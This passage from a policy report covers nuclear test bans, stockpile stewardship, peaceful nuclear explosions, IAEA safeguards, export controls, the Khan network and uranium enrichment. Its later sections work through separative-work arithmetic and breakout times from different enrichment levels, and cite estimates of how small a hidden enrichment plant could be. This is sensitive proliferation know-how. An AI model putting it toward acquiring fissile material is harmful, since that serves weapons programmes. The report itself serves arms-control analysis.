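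*Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a report for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, explains that boosting starts only after the core has released a good deal of fission energy. If the fission falls slightly short, the gas may not fuse properly. The primary may then be too weak to ignite the second stage, and the weapon delivers only a small fraction of its intended yield. Designers cannot check this with a tiny experiment, because the right conditions exist only in an explosion that is already large.

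Very small secret tests are therefore of limited use to inexperienced states. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) repeats an earlier finding that such tests would not let these states master weapons more advanced than those they could build without testing.

A newcomer can learn quickly from larger tests. China exploded its first full hydrogen bomb in its sixth test, in 1967. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the yield of North Korea's sixth test, in 2017, at more than 150 kilotons, though outsiders cannot be sure which design North Korea used. To keep a determined state from building powerful weapons, a ban has to prevent even a handful of tests.

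India's position is less certain. It announced a successful thermonuclear test in May 1998, but foreign seismologists estimated a much lower yield than India claimed, and an Indian scientist involved in the test later said the device had not fully worked. The National Academy of Sciences thought India and Pakistan could use more tests to perfect boosted and thermonuclear weapons, which would give them far more explosive power from the same fissile material.

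### Experiments during the 1958 moratorium

American designers learned early what can go wrong when tests stop. Older bombs kept the fissile material apart from the explosive until just before use, so an accident could not cause a nuclear explosion. This separation was difficult or impossible in the new boosted primaries, so designers tried to make them "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation of the explosive at any single point would produce no nuclear yield. More than a third of the 29 tests Los Alamos carried out on boosted designs between 1955 and 1957 were safety tests.

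In June 1959, eight months into the moratorium, two Los Alamos scientists reported that a weapon's safety might depend heavily on where its explosive first went off. Their report cast doubt on the safety of four weapon systems that had entered service the year before. The armed forces halted some production and tightened their handling rules.

Los Alamos proposed what it called hydronuclear experiments. Scientists would start with a weapon containing so little fissile material that no chain reaction could occur, set off the explosive, and repeat the experiment with slightly more material each time. They would stop as soon as they could tell how the full weapon would behave. President Eisenhower approved the plan on the understanding that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than a pound of explosive, and his government decided that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test".

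Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments underground from January 1960, and the Livermore laboratory carried out a smaller number in Nevada. The largest at Los Alamos released as much fission energy as 0.4 pounds (about 180 grams) of explosive. A one-kiloton test releases about 5.5 million times as much.

The experiments confirmed that some weapons were unsafe, but the laboratory could not always fix them. Designers had already tested a safer version of one weapon at full yield before the moratorium, so the armed forces could switch to it. A bomber carrying weapons of this type later crashed at Palomares in Spain. The explosive in two of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a nuclear explosion would have been over a thousand times more likely without the change. Designers knew how to make another weapon safe,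 but they needed a long series of tests after the moratorium ended to find out how well the safe version would perform.

Thorn and Westervelt concluded that a country relying on nuclear weapons "can get into serious trouble" when it stops testing. Both worked at a weapons laboratory that had an interest in more tests, but their account is good evidence about 1958, when boosted weapons were only a few years old. It is weaker evidence about 1992, because by then the United States had tested for another three decades, had far better computers, and was mostly maintaining weapons it had already proved.

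Only a few of the experiments at Los Alamos started a self-sustaining chain reaction, so the CTBT would still allow most of them.

### Stockpile stewardship

After its last test in 1992, the United States built a programme called stockpile stewardship to maintain its weapons without nuclear explosions. Technicians take weapons apart to look for damage from ageing. Scientists run computer models of how a weapon works and compare the results with experiments and records of past tests. The United States had carried out 34 subcritical experiments in Nevada by August 2026 and, according to SWP, plans to reach three a year by the end of the decade.

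Two other facilities are used to study different stages of a nuclear explosion. At Los Alamos, a machine called DARHT takes X-ray pictures of a mock primary while explosives crush it. At Livermore, the lasers of the National Ignition Facility compress tiny capsules of fusion fuel, which lets scientists study fusion without a bomb. SWP puts the annual cost of stewardship at $10 billion to $16 billion. Each year the heads of the weapons laboratories and the commander of US nuclear forces judge whether the weapons still work and whether any problem requires a nuclear test.

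Evidence that this approach works has grown. The Academy's 2002 panel, which included three former directors of weapons laboratories, found that "no need was ever identified" for regular test explosions of weapons in the stockpile, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*. Ten years later the National Research Council found that American scientists were better able to maintain the stockpile without tests than the 2002 panel had expected. Supporters of testing reply that the plutonium in the weapons is still ageing and that many of the computer models depend on Cold War data.

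Other countries have used different methods. Russia regularly replaces the plutonium cores of its warheads, according to *Can the United States Immediately Return to Nuclear Testing?*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. France could not be sure of making exact copies of its old warheads, so it chose a design it called "robust", meaning less sensitive to small changes. It checked this concept in its last tests in 1995, shortly before signing the CTBT.

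Stewardship therefore works best for states that have tested a great deal, because they have the most data to check their models against. The United States also has the money for large laboratories. The National Research Council found that even experienced states can be confident only in weapons within the range of designs they have tested.

### Arsenals since 1996

All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their forces, and most are thought to be adding warheads. The warhead estimates below come from Kristensen and colleagues and cover weapons available to the armed forces at the start of 2026. The explosion counts come from SIPRI.

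| Country | Known explosions | Usable warheads | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 715 | 4,400 | possibly rising |
| United States | 1,032 | 3,700 | slowly falling |
| China | 45 | 620 | rising |
| France | 210 | 290 | stable |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 225 | probably rising |
| India | 3 | 190 | rising |
| Pakistan | 2 | 170 | rising |
| Israel | none confirmed | 90 | stable |
| North Korea | 6 | 60 | rising |

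The world has about 12,187 nuclear warheads, including retired ones, down from a peak of roughly 70,300 in 1986. Most of the reduction happened in the 1990s. The total is still falling because Russia and the United States are dismantling old weapons, but the number of usable warheads is rising. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts about 130 more usable warheads than a year earlier, though part of the increase comes from a revised estimate of Russian forces.

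China is the clearest example of growth without open testing. Its arsenal has roughly doubled in recent years from about 300 warheads, and it now has more intercontinental missile launchers than either Russia or the United States. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) reports that China is also building a new class of missile submarine and has given some bombers a nuclear role again. Even if the disputed event of June 2020 was a nuclear test, China did not need it to build more warheads of a design it had already tested.

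The United States has also produced modified weapons. It finished making the B61-12 bomb in 2024 and completed the first B61-13, intended for hardened and large targets, in 2025. The B61-12 reuses nuclear parts from older bombs and adds a guided tail. This can be worth more than a larger explosion. A common rule of thumb is that a weapon's effectiveness against a hardened target is proportional to

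*Y*^(2/3) / *C*²,

where *Y* is the yield and *C* is the typical distance by which the weapon misses. Halving *C* makes the weapon four times as effective. To get the same improvement from yield alone, designers would need an explosion eight times as large, since 8^(2/3) = 4.

States can improve guidance and develop new missiles, submarines and aircraft without nuclear tests. Russia has deployed a manoeuvring hypersonic weapon and is testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The end of testing has held back new kinds of nuclear explosive, but it has not limited the number of weapons or prevented most improvements in delivering them.

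### Who gained from the ban

One interpretation is that the end of testing preserved an American and Russian lead, since both countries had tested many designs and newcomers had tested few. CSIS notes that Chinese officials have long resented this difference. The National Academy of Sciences thought that further tests could help China make smaller, lighter warheads, making it easier to put several on one missile. The Academy could not see how new tests would let Russia threaten the United States much more than it already did.

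Another interpretation is that the leading states gave up tests they no longer needed. France and China finished their last tests before signing the CTBT, and American advisers had concluded that the US arsenal would remain reliable without further testing. The Partial Test Ban Treaty fits this interpretation even better. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

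Both interpretations can be true, since a ban that requires the leaders to give up little can still preserve their lead. The leaders did give up some tests they wanted, such as the 15 that Congress had allowed in 1992 and the very small explosions that several had hoped to exempt from the CTBT. The ban probably prevented a modest number of tests for safety and new designs, but it did not endanger any major arsenal.

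It is harder to show that the ban slowed newcomers. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested after the CTBT opened for signature. India's restraint since 1998 is the best evidence of an effect, because the country stopped testing despite an obvious technical reason to continue. But it had also shown the world that it had the bomb, and another test would have brought more sanctions.

The question of who would gain from new tests became urgent after President Trump ordered testing in October 2025. *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* (Kulacki, 2025) argued that if the United States tested, China would follow and benefit most, and CSIS and SWP argued the same. The reasoning is that each extra test usually teaches designers less, and China has tested far less than the United States. According to SWP, China also recorded its tests with poorer instruments. American laboratory leaders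 say they have no technical need to test.

The United States might also be slow to start. CSIS reports that the government was supposed to be able to conduct an underground test within 36 months, but had not requested separate funding for this since 2010. A Clinton-era presidential directive allows six to ten months for a simple test with few instruments and up to five years for tests to develop a new weapon. A quick American test would therefore have mostly political value.

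Some supporters accept this. Riddle's *US nuclear tests will seal the demise of arms control* reports that Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, thinks testing would show resolve even without a scientific need. Riddle replies that years of American hints about testing have not made China or Russia more willing to negotiate. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth instead told reporters that nuclear war is less likely "if you know what you have and make sure it operates properly" (quoted in Losey).

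The argument that China would gain most is convincing for new designs, but it has little bearing on the size of China's arsenal. The National Academy of Sciences pointed out in 2002 that, using designs it had already tested, China could expand its forces considerably and put several warheads on a missile. The argument is also weaker if China is already testing in secret. In April 2025, the French research institute Ifri found only limited public evidence that Russia, China or the United States was seriously considering a return to explosive tests.

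### Plowshare, the American civil programme

The CTBT also bans nuclear explosions for civil engineering, which both superpowers once tried to develop. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set up Project Plowshare, named after the biblical promise to beat swords into ploughshares. Nordyke, who had directed an arms control centre at Livermore, gives the most detailed account in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (1998). He counts 28 Plowshare tests, one more than the official total: 12 field experiments and 16 tests of special devices.

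Engineers first hoped to use nuclear explosions for digging. In July 1962 they buried a 104-kiloton device, Sedan, 194 metres down in the Nevada desert and blew out a crater nearly 400 metres wide. That year they abandoned a plan to blast a harbour in northern Alaska, but they later studied a sea-level canal across Central America to replace the Panama Canal. To reduce fallout, they developed explosives that got very little of their energy from fission. Each would release less radioactive fission debris into the air than a fission explosion equivalent to 20 tonnes of TNT. In 1970 a presidential commission recommended digging the canal by conventional means, and the nuclear excavation programme soon ended.

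Projects to produce natural gas got further. Some rock holds gas so tightly that little flows into a well, and engineers hoped that a deep explosion would crack the rock open. They tried this with the 29-kiloton Gasbuggy explosion in New Mexico in 1967 and the 40-kiloton Rulison explosion in Colorado in 1969 (yields from NNSS, 2023). In 1973, for Project Rio Blanco, they set off three 33-kiloton devices in one Colorado well. Gasbuggy increased gas production to between six and eight times the previous rate, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program*.

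The gas contained radioactive tritium. Designers reduced the amount until, by Nordyke's account, people using the gas would have received less than one percent of natural background radiation, but consumers still did not want it. The economics were also poor, since a gas industry using this method would have needed hundreds of nuclear explosions over several decades. The Amusing Planet blog article *Natural Gas Extraction by Nuclear Explosion* (2022) says that the programme had spent about $82 million by 1974 and could expect to recover only 15 to 40 percent of it in 25 years. The blog is a weak source for exact figures, but Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Gasbuggy, a plowshare program* also reports that nobody ever showed the method could pay.

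Colorado passed a law in 1974 requiring a public vote before any nuclear explosion in the state, as A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado records. Plowshare ended in 1977.

### The larger Soviet programme

In 1958 the chief Soviet delegate to a Geneva conference attacked Plowshare as a "cover" for weapons testing. By 1965 the Soviet Union had started its own programme, which carried out 122 explosions using 128 devices by 1988. Most of the devices had yields between 2 and 20 kilotons, and the programme tried 13 applications.

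More than half the explosions were used either to map rock deep below the surface, by recording the waves they produced, or to hollow out cavities in underground salt for storing liquids from gas fields. The mapping produced much useful data. The storage was less successful, because almost half the cavities at two major sites failed, with water leaking in. Nuclear explosions also sealed four burning or leaking gas wells that Soviet engineers could not close by other means. Early results from oil and gas wells looked good, but the industry never adopted the method on a large scale.

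The Soviet Union also planned a canal to carry water from northern rivers towards the Caspian Sea. In 1971 engineers set off three charges along the route, but the sides of the crater slumped, which showed that much of the ground was unsuitable. Officials were also losing interest because of the possible effects of diverting water from the Arctic Ocean.

Radioactive gas escaped at 26 sites, mostly when workers drilled back into the cavities or put them to industrial use. The worst accident happened in Siberia, where an explosion melted the frozen ground around its shaft and released gas and particles. The authorities kept the programme secret and seldom told nearby residents what they were doing. Nordyke judges several applications worthwhile, but says that Russia must forever restrict and monitor more than 100 sites where radioactive material is buried.

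### The promise in the NPT and India's explosion

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids non-nuclear states from making nuclear explosives even for peaceful uses such as digging canals, because the same device could be used as a bomb. In return, Article V promised them the benefits of peaceful explosions without discrimination, with nuclear states carrying out the explosions. The IAEA opened an office to coordinate requests and held five technical meetings between 1970 and 1976. Governments studied a canal across southern Thailand and another to bring Mediterranean water into an Egyptian desert basin, but no state ever carried out an explosion under Article V.

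India attended some of the meetings and expressed interest in using explosions to mine copper. It had refused to join the NPT, so the treaty did not stop it from building its own device. On 18 May 1974 it set off an underground explosion in the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful experiment to study cracked rock, ground motion and the containment of radioactivity. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Many governments rejected the explanation, and supplier countries soon tightened their export controls.

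India made the kind of measurements a civil programme would need but never followed them with a civil project. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the work, acknowledged that the device had been a bomb.

The United States and the Soviet Union also had trouble telling civil devices from weapons when they negotiated the 150-kiloton limit on weapons tests. Soviet negotiators wanted a higher limit of 400 to 600 kilotons for civil projects such as the canal. The Americans objected that a country could use civil explosions to get around the limit. Under the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976, each civil device could yield up to 150 kilotons, but a group fired together could total up to 1,500. For any group above 150 kilotons, the other country could place instruments nearby to measure each explosion. Neither country carried out a civil explosion large enough for these inspections.

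In talks on a full test ban the next year, Soviet delegates informally suggested three ways to continue civil explosions. Each side could use the other's devices, show the other its designs, or build devices jointly. The Americans showed little interest. In November 1977, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev accepted a pause in civil explosions for as long as a test ban lasted. The talks later failed for other reasons.

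China raised the issue of peaceful nuclear explosions again in the CTBT talks of the 1990s, although it had no civil programme. In June 1996 it dropped its demand for an exemption and agreed to leave the question to a review conference, which diplomats expected about ten years later. The conference has not taken place because the treaty has never entered into force.

### Why civil explosions ended

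Poor economics and public opposition explain the end of Plowshare better than treaties do. No treaty prohibited the American gas explosions, which were deep underground and well below 150 kilotons. James Schlesinger, who became chairman of the AEC in 1971, recognised that civil explosions could matter economically only if companies used them at many sites, and that each new site risked contamination and local opposition.

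Treaties mattered more for digging. A crater explosion releases some radioactivity into the air, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids explosions that send radioactive debris across a border. In January 1965 the Soviet Union made a reservoir in Kazakhstan with a 140-kiloton explosion. Radioactivity reached Japan, and the United States complained. Nordyke points out that the English text prohibits radioactive "debris" abroad, while the Russian text refers to "fallout", which might permit gases. Soviet planners still worried about the rule when they considered their canal, but the failed crater and environmental objections gave them other reasons to give up. The Americans had abandoned their Alaskan harbour before the treaty existed.

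Restraint on weapons testing had its clearest effect on the Soviet programme of civil nuclear explosions. The Soviet Union stopped them during its pause in weapons tests from 1985 to 1987, resumed them, and ended them for good when it paused weapons tests again in 1989. Some applications still seemed useful to their supporters, but several had failed or never spread beyond a few sites. Newspapers were also beginning to report on the contamination, so the programme might have shrunk even without the pause.

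## Separating civil from military use: safeguards, export controls and enrichment

Governments could ban civil nuclear explosions without giving up much, because almost nobody still wanted them. But about 30 countries run nuclear power reactors, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) affirms their right to the technology. Governments therefore have to let the civil industry operate while keeping its material out of weapons, and they rely mainly on safeguards and export controls to do this.

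### How safeguards work

Under its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, a state without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material and where it keeps it. It also gives the agency each facility's design, and inspectors check that the building matches the design and has no hidden pipes or exits.

The operator then keeps accounts of the material, much as a bank does of money. At the end of each period, inspectors measure the stock and work out

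material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

At a power reactor, the amount of nuclear material unaccounted for should be zero, because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. In a plant that handles liquids, powders or gas, it is never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to pipes. Suppose a large reprocessing plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and the standard error of its accounts is one percent, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, they have a 95 percent chance of noticing a loss only when it reaches about 3.3 standard errors, or roughly 260 kilograms, which is enough for more than 30 weapons.

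To supplement the accounts, inspectors therefore put seals on containers and reactor parts and install cameras in places such as spent fuel stores, then return to check the seals and collect the recordings, as NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* describes. Some equipment sends its data to the agency remotely. If a state breaks the seals or removes the cameras, inspectors lose "continuity of knowledge". They can install new equipment later, but they may never find out what happened in between.

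The IAEA glossary of safeguards terms lists ways a state might try to deceive inspectors. The state could falsify records, replace fuel with dummies, or borrow material from another site during an inspection. It could also take small amounts of material over a long time and hide the loss within the measurement error.

If the agency cannot resolve a discrepancy, its director general reports to the 35-state Board of Governors. The board can find the state in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993. The IAEA cannot impose penalties itself. The Security Council can order sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

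By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force (IAEA, 2025). The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024, and it has a core group of just over 275 inspectors. In 2014, safeguards received €131 million of the agency's €341.6 million regular budget, plus €31.8 million in extra contributions (IAEA, 2015). The United States spends many times as much each year on maintaining its warheads. The IAEA has since complained that funding has not kept pace with demand.

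### How much material, and how fast

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The table lists these amounts, how long a prepared state would need to turn the material into metal weapon parts, and how quickly the agency aims to detect a theft. The detection goals come from IAEA training material.

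| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Either of these in spent fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20%, including natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 12 months |

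These quantities allow for manufacturing losses and are not the minimum needed for a bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about six kilograms of plutonium, and a skilled designer could use less. The conversion times assume that a cheating state has already built and tested the necessary workshops and made the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA also assumes that the state has planned each step to minimise the risk of discovery before it has a device.

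For separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the conversion time is shorter than the detection goal. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish weapon parts about three weeks before the agency expected to detect the loss. For these materials, safeguards deter cheating mainly by making prompt discovery likely, but they cannot guarantee a warning in time to stop the first bomb.

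### Iraq's hidden programme

Safeguards failed in a different way in Iraq, which had joined the NPT in 1969. About twice a year, inspectors checked the declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found it all in place. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors did not visit because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them.

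Iraq's main enrichment method was electromagnetic separation. A magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones follow a tighter curve and land in a separate collector. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb but soon gave it up as inefficient. Much of the design was public, and export officials paid little attention to it. Iraq was also working on centrifuges with help from German engineers.

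Other governments learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and a defector and satellite images helped them decide where to look. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying parts of the separation machines. That September inspectors found documents on weapon design and refused to hand them back, so Iraqi troops held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days.

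When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had not yet enriched enough uranium for a bomb. It then decided to make a single weapon more quickly by extracting the highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded research reactor fuel. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and correctly reported that none was missing. The bombing of Iraq two months later interrupted the plan, which inspectors discovered only in 1995.

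The failure came more from the rules than from careless inspectors. When governments negotiated the standard safeguards agreement around 1970, West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries wanted to protect commercial secrets and keep inspections cheap. Routine inspections therefore covered only agreed points at declared facilities. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that this system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although other governments discovered the weapons programmes, or the states running them gave them up, before they produced a bomb.

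### What the Additional Protocol changed

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2. The agency could introduce some of the measures, including environmental sampling, under its existing powers. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories search the dust for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. Even well-run enrichment plants shed these particles, and the composition of the particles shows how far a plant has enriched its uranium.

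Other measures needed the consent of each state, and in 1997 the agency's board approved them as the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol must report on activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts, and on its uranium mines and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They used these rights 78 times in 2014.

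Without the protocol, the IAEA can normally conclude only that a country's declared material has stayed in peaceful use. The protocol allows it to conclude, after a broad review, that it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

Baker found no known major failure of this stronger system. That is encouraging, but there have been few known attempts to cheat under it. About 140 states have the protocol in force, according to Robichaud's essay in Asterisk, but it is voluntary, and a government planning a secret plant can refuse it. Even where the protocol is in force, inspectors need some reason to look at a particular building, and they often depend on tips from national intelligence agencies.

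### Export controls and the Khan network

Export controls are meant to stop a state from getting the equipment for a secret plant. In 1974 a committee of exporting countries published a "trigger list" of nuclear goods whose sale to a state without nuclear weapons triggered a requirement for safeguards. India's nuclear explosion that year persuaded the main exporters to do more. They began to meet privately in London, and their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

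The Nuclear Suppliers Group asks its members to be cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, even under safeguards. In 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, it added a list of dual-use goods such as precision machine tools and very strong steel. Its guidelines are voluntary, and each government decides on its own export licences. In 2008 the group made an exception to allow civil nuclear trade with India, although India had not joined the NPT. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) listed other pressures on the system, including brokers in countries that have no export controls and new suppliers with little experience of applying them.

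Controls affected which technologies states could buy. In the 1970s, American pressure helped persuade France to withdraw from contracts to build reprocessing plants in South Korea and Pakistan. South Korea did not get its plant, but Pakistan turned to uranium enrichment with the help of a man who had worked in Europe's civil nuclear industry.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. He took centrifuge plans back to Pakistan, which then bought components one by one from European firms. Many of the parts were not on any control list. From the late 1980s Khan sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through traders and workshops in countries including Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates.

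American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. In 2003 they followed centrifuge parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and had it intercepted. Khan's network collapsed soon afterwards, and in 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to control exports of this kind.

Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the Khan network, which many people see as a disaster for non-proliferation, slowed its customers down. Urenco had already abandoned the design that Khan took. The plans were incomplete and did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan had been planning a simpler machine and had to start again. Libya and Iran received the same difficult design, along with used and broken parts. Because the customers all used similar components,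 intelligence agencies knew what to look for, and knowledge of the design later helped foreign governments sabotage Iranian centrifuges.

North Korea fits this argument less well. It chose a better Pakistani design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Montgomery replies that its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not speed up that test. The argument also depends on what Khan's customers would have done without him. His help may have delayed Iran and Libya by years if they would otherwise have built simple machines of their own. If they would have built nothing, even a bad design helped them, and Iran eventually made its version work on a large scale.

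### Can states build centrifuges unaided?

The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, a former adviser to the US State Department, believes that export controls can no longer stop most states from enriching uranium. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any materials that exporters could control. Ordinary engineering has improved since then, so building one no longer requires the most advanced tools.

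A centrifuge is a tube that spins uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier uranium-238 moves outward slightly more than uranium-235, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. A longer tube separates more, but as it accelerates it passes through speeds at which it bends and vibrates, which can destroy it. The simple machines in Kemp's argument are short enough to stay below the first of these speeds. The design that Khan took had several tubes joined by flexible sections and had to pass through these speeds.

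Kemp drew on the history of about 20 centrifuge programmes, interviews with people who had run some of them, and once-secret American and British studies. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries succeeded with minimal technical resources. Kemp estimates, as quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), that a plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year would need a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator, and might cost as little as $20 million. Inspectors and satellites would have great difficulty finding it.

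Kemp would keep controls because he thinks they still hinder advanced centrifuges and other routes to the bomb, and can hinder governments that manage research badly, such as Libya's. But he concludes that governments should put more effort into reducing states' reasons for wanting weapons. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that most countries with centrifuge technology, including Italy and Sweden, never went on to build a bomb.

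One weakness in the argument is that Italy and Sweden had strong industries and engineers, whereas several of the states that later tried hardest to get centrifuges did not. Montgomery emphasises tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn on the job and cannot fully write down. A state without it may have a complete set of drawings and still fail. He also notes that governments with poor management and little confidence in their own engineers tend to look for shortcuts abroad, which exposes them to export controls and foreign spies.

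One of Kemp's own estimates partly answers this. Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, while programmes that developed simple machines on their own took two years on average. Pakistan might therefore have finished sooner without foreign plans. The comparison is rough, because the countries differed in much more than their choice of machine, but it suggests that states such as Pakistan were held back partly by a bad choice of machine, which a future government could avoid.

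Iran's purchases give more direct evidence that controls still matter. Enrichment plants need pressure transducers, which measure the pressure of the gas. Fewer than ten firms worldwide make them, according to The Diplomat's *The Chinese Smuggler and the Iran Deal* (2016). According to testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The China-Iran Nuclear Pipeline* (2015), Iran could not make its own and had to keep buying replacements because each lasted only about three years. But the same testimony said Iran had considerable success in evading the sanctions, largely through China. A small plant of the kind Kemp describes would also need far fewer transducers than Iran's.

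*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) offers a broader reply, arguing that the number of new nuclear states depends largely on competition between suppliers. When many countries are selling, a buyer can play them off against each other and get dangerous technology with few conditions. Fewer states acquire nuclear weapons when great powers cooperate to restrain sellers. Gheorghe counts seven states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014.

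This pattern fits the theory, but ten cases are too few to rule out other explanations. The first group includes the United States, which had no foreign supplier of finished technology, and the later decline could reflect falling demand. Gheorghe and Kemp may each be right about a different period. Controls may have mattered greatly in the 1970s, when few countries could build a centrifuge, and may matter less now. They would still slow a state down, because having to make everything itself would lead to more delays and mistakes.

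### How much work enrichment takes

An enrichment plant splits its feed into a richer product and a poorer waste stream called tails. Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU). A given centrifuge does roughly the same amount of separative work in a year whether it is making reactor fuel or bomb material, so a plant's capacity to make fuel is also capacity to make bomb material.

The calculation uses a value function,

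V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)),

where *x* is the fraction of uranium-235. The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium gets closer to being pure uranium-235 or pure uranium-238. Physicists chose this formula so that one small step of separation adds the same value to a kilogram of uranium whatever its starting mixture. The work a plant has to do is the value of what comes out minus the value of what goes in, with each value multiplied by the mass in kilograms.

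Take one kilogram of 90 percent uranium made from natural uranium, which contains 0.711 percent uranium-235, with tails of 0.3 percent. The amount of uranium-235 going in must equal the amount coming out, so the feed is

(0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 218.2 kilograms,

which leaves 217.2 kilograms of tails. The values are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the work is

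1 × 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 percent is done by the time it reaches 4 percent, the level used in reactor fuel. A plant needs about 5.3 separative work units (SWU) to make a kilogram of 4 percent fuel. Making one kilogram at 90 percent takes 27.1 kilograms of that fuel, if the leftover uranium is at the natural level and is reused as feed. The first stage therefore takes 27.1 × 5.3, or about 143 SWU, which is 74 percent of the total, and going from 4 to 90 percent takes the remaining 50 or so.

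The reason is how much uranium-238 the plant has to remove. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 4 percent enrichment there are 24, so the plant has already removed more than four fifths of them. At 60 percent there is less than one, and going from there to 90 percent takes only about 3 SWU per kilogram of product if the leftover uranium is still enriched to 4 percent.

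### From work to breakout time

Breakout time is the time a state needs to make enough fissile material for one weapon after deciding to do so. The IAEA's 25 kilograms of uranium-235 correspond to about 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. The table shows how long a plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would take to produce that amount. The rows for natural and 4 percent uranium use the tails given above, and the other two assume tails of 4 percent.

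| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,100 kg | 5,360 SWU | 13 months |
| 4% | 750 kg | 1,380 SWU | 100 days |
| 20% | 150 kg | 280 SWU | 20 days |
| 60% | 43 kg | 90 SWU | 6–7 days |

The number of centrifuges a plant needs depends on the output of each machine. Urenco's early models did 1 SWU a year or less, and its later ones approach 100, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. The same plant could therefore contain 5,000 old machines or little more than 50 modern ones. Controls on advanced centrifuges still matter, even if Kemp is right about simple ones, because a smaller plant is easier to hide.

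Real plants would usually take longer than the table suggests. Operators might have to reconnect the centrifuges or pass the uranium through them several times, and some material would stay in the pipes. The state would also need a working bomb design and one to three weeks to turn the uranium into metal parts. But the table shows how much a stockpile shortens the last step. Iran had accumulated uranium enriched to 60 percent before the attacks on its nuclear sites in 2025, so a fairly small number of surviving or hidden centrifuges could have mattered a great deal.

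The IAEA aims to detect the loss of low-enriched uranium within 12 months, but a plant of this size could turn it into bomb material in just over three months. Inspectors compensate by visiting enrichment plants more often and without warning. Even so, an inspection is useful only if other governments can decide on a response and carry it out in the time that remains.

### Where the line between civil and military use lies

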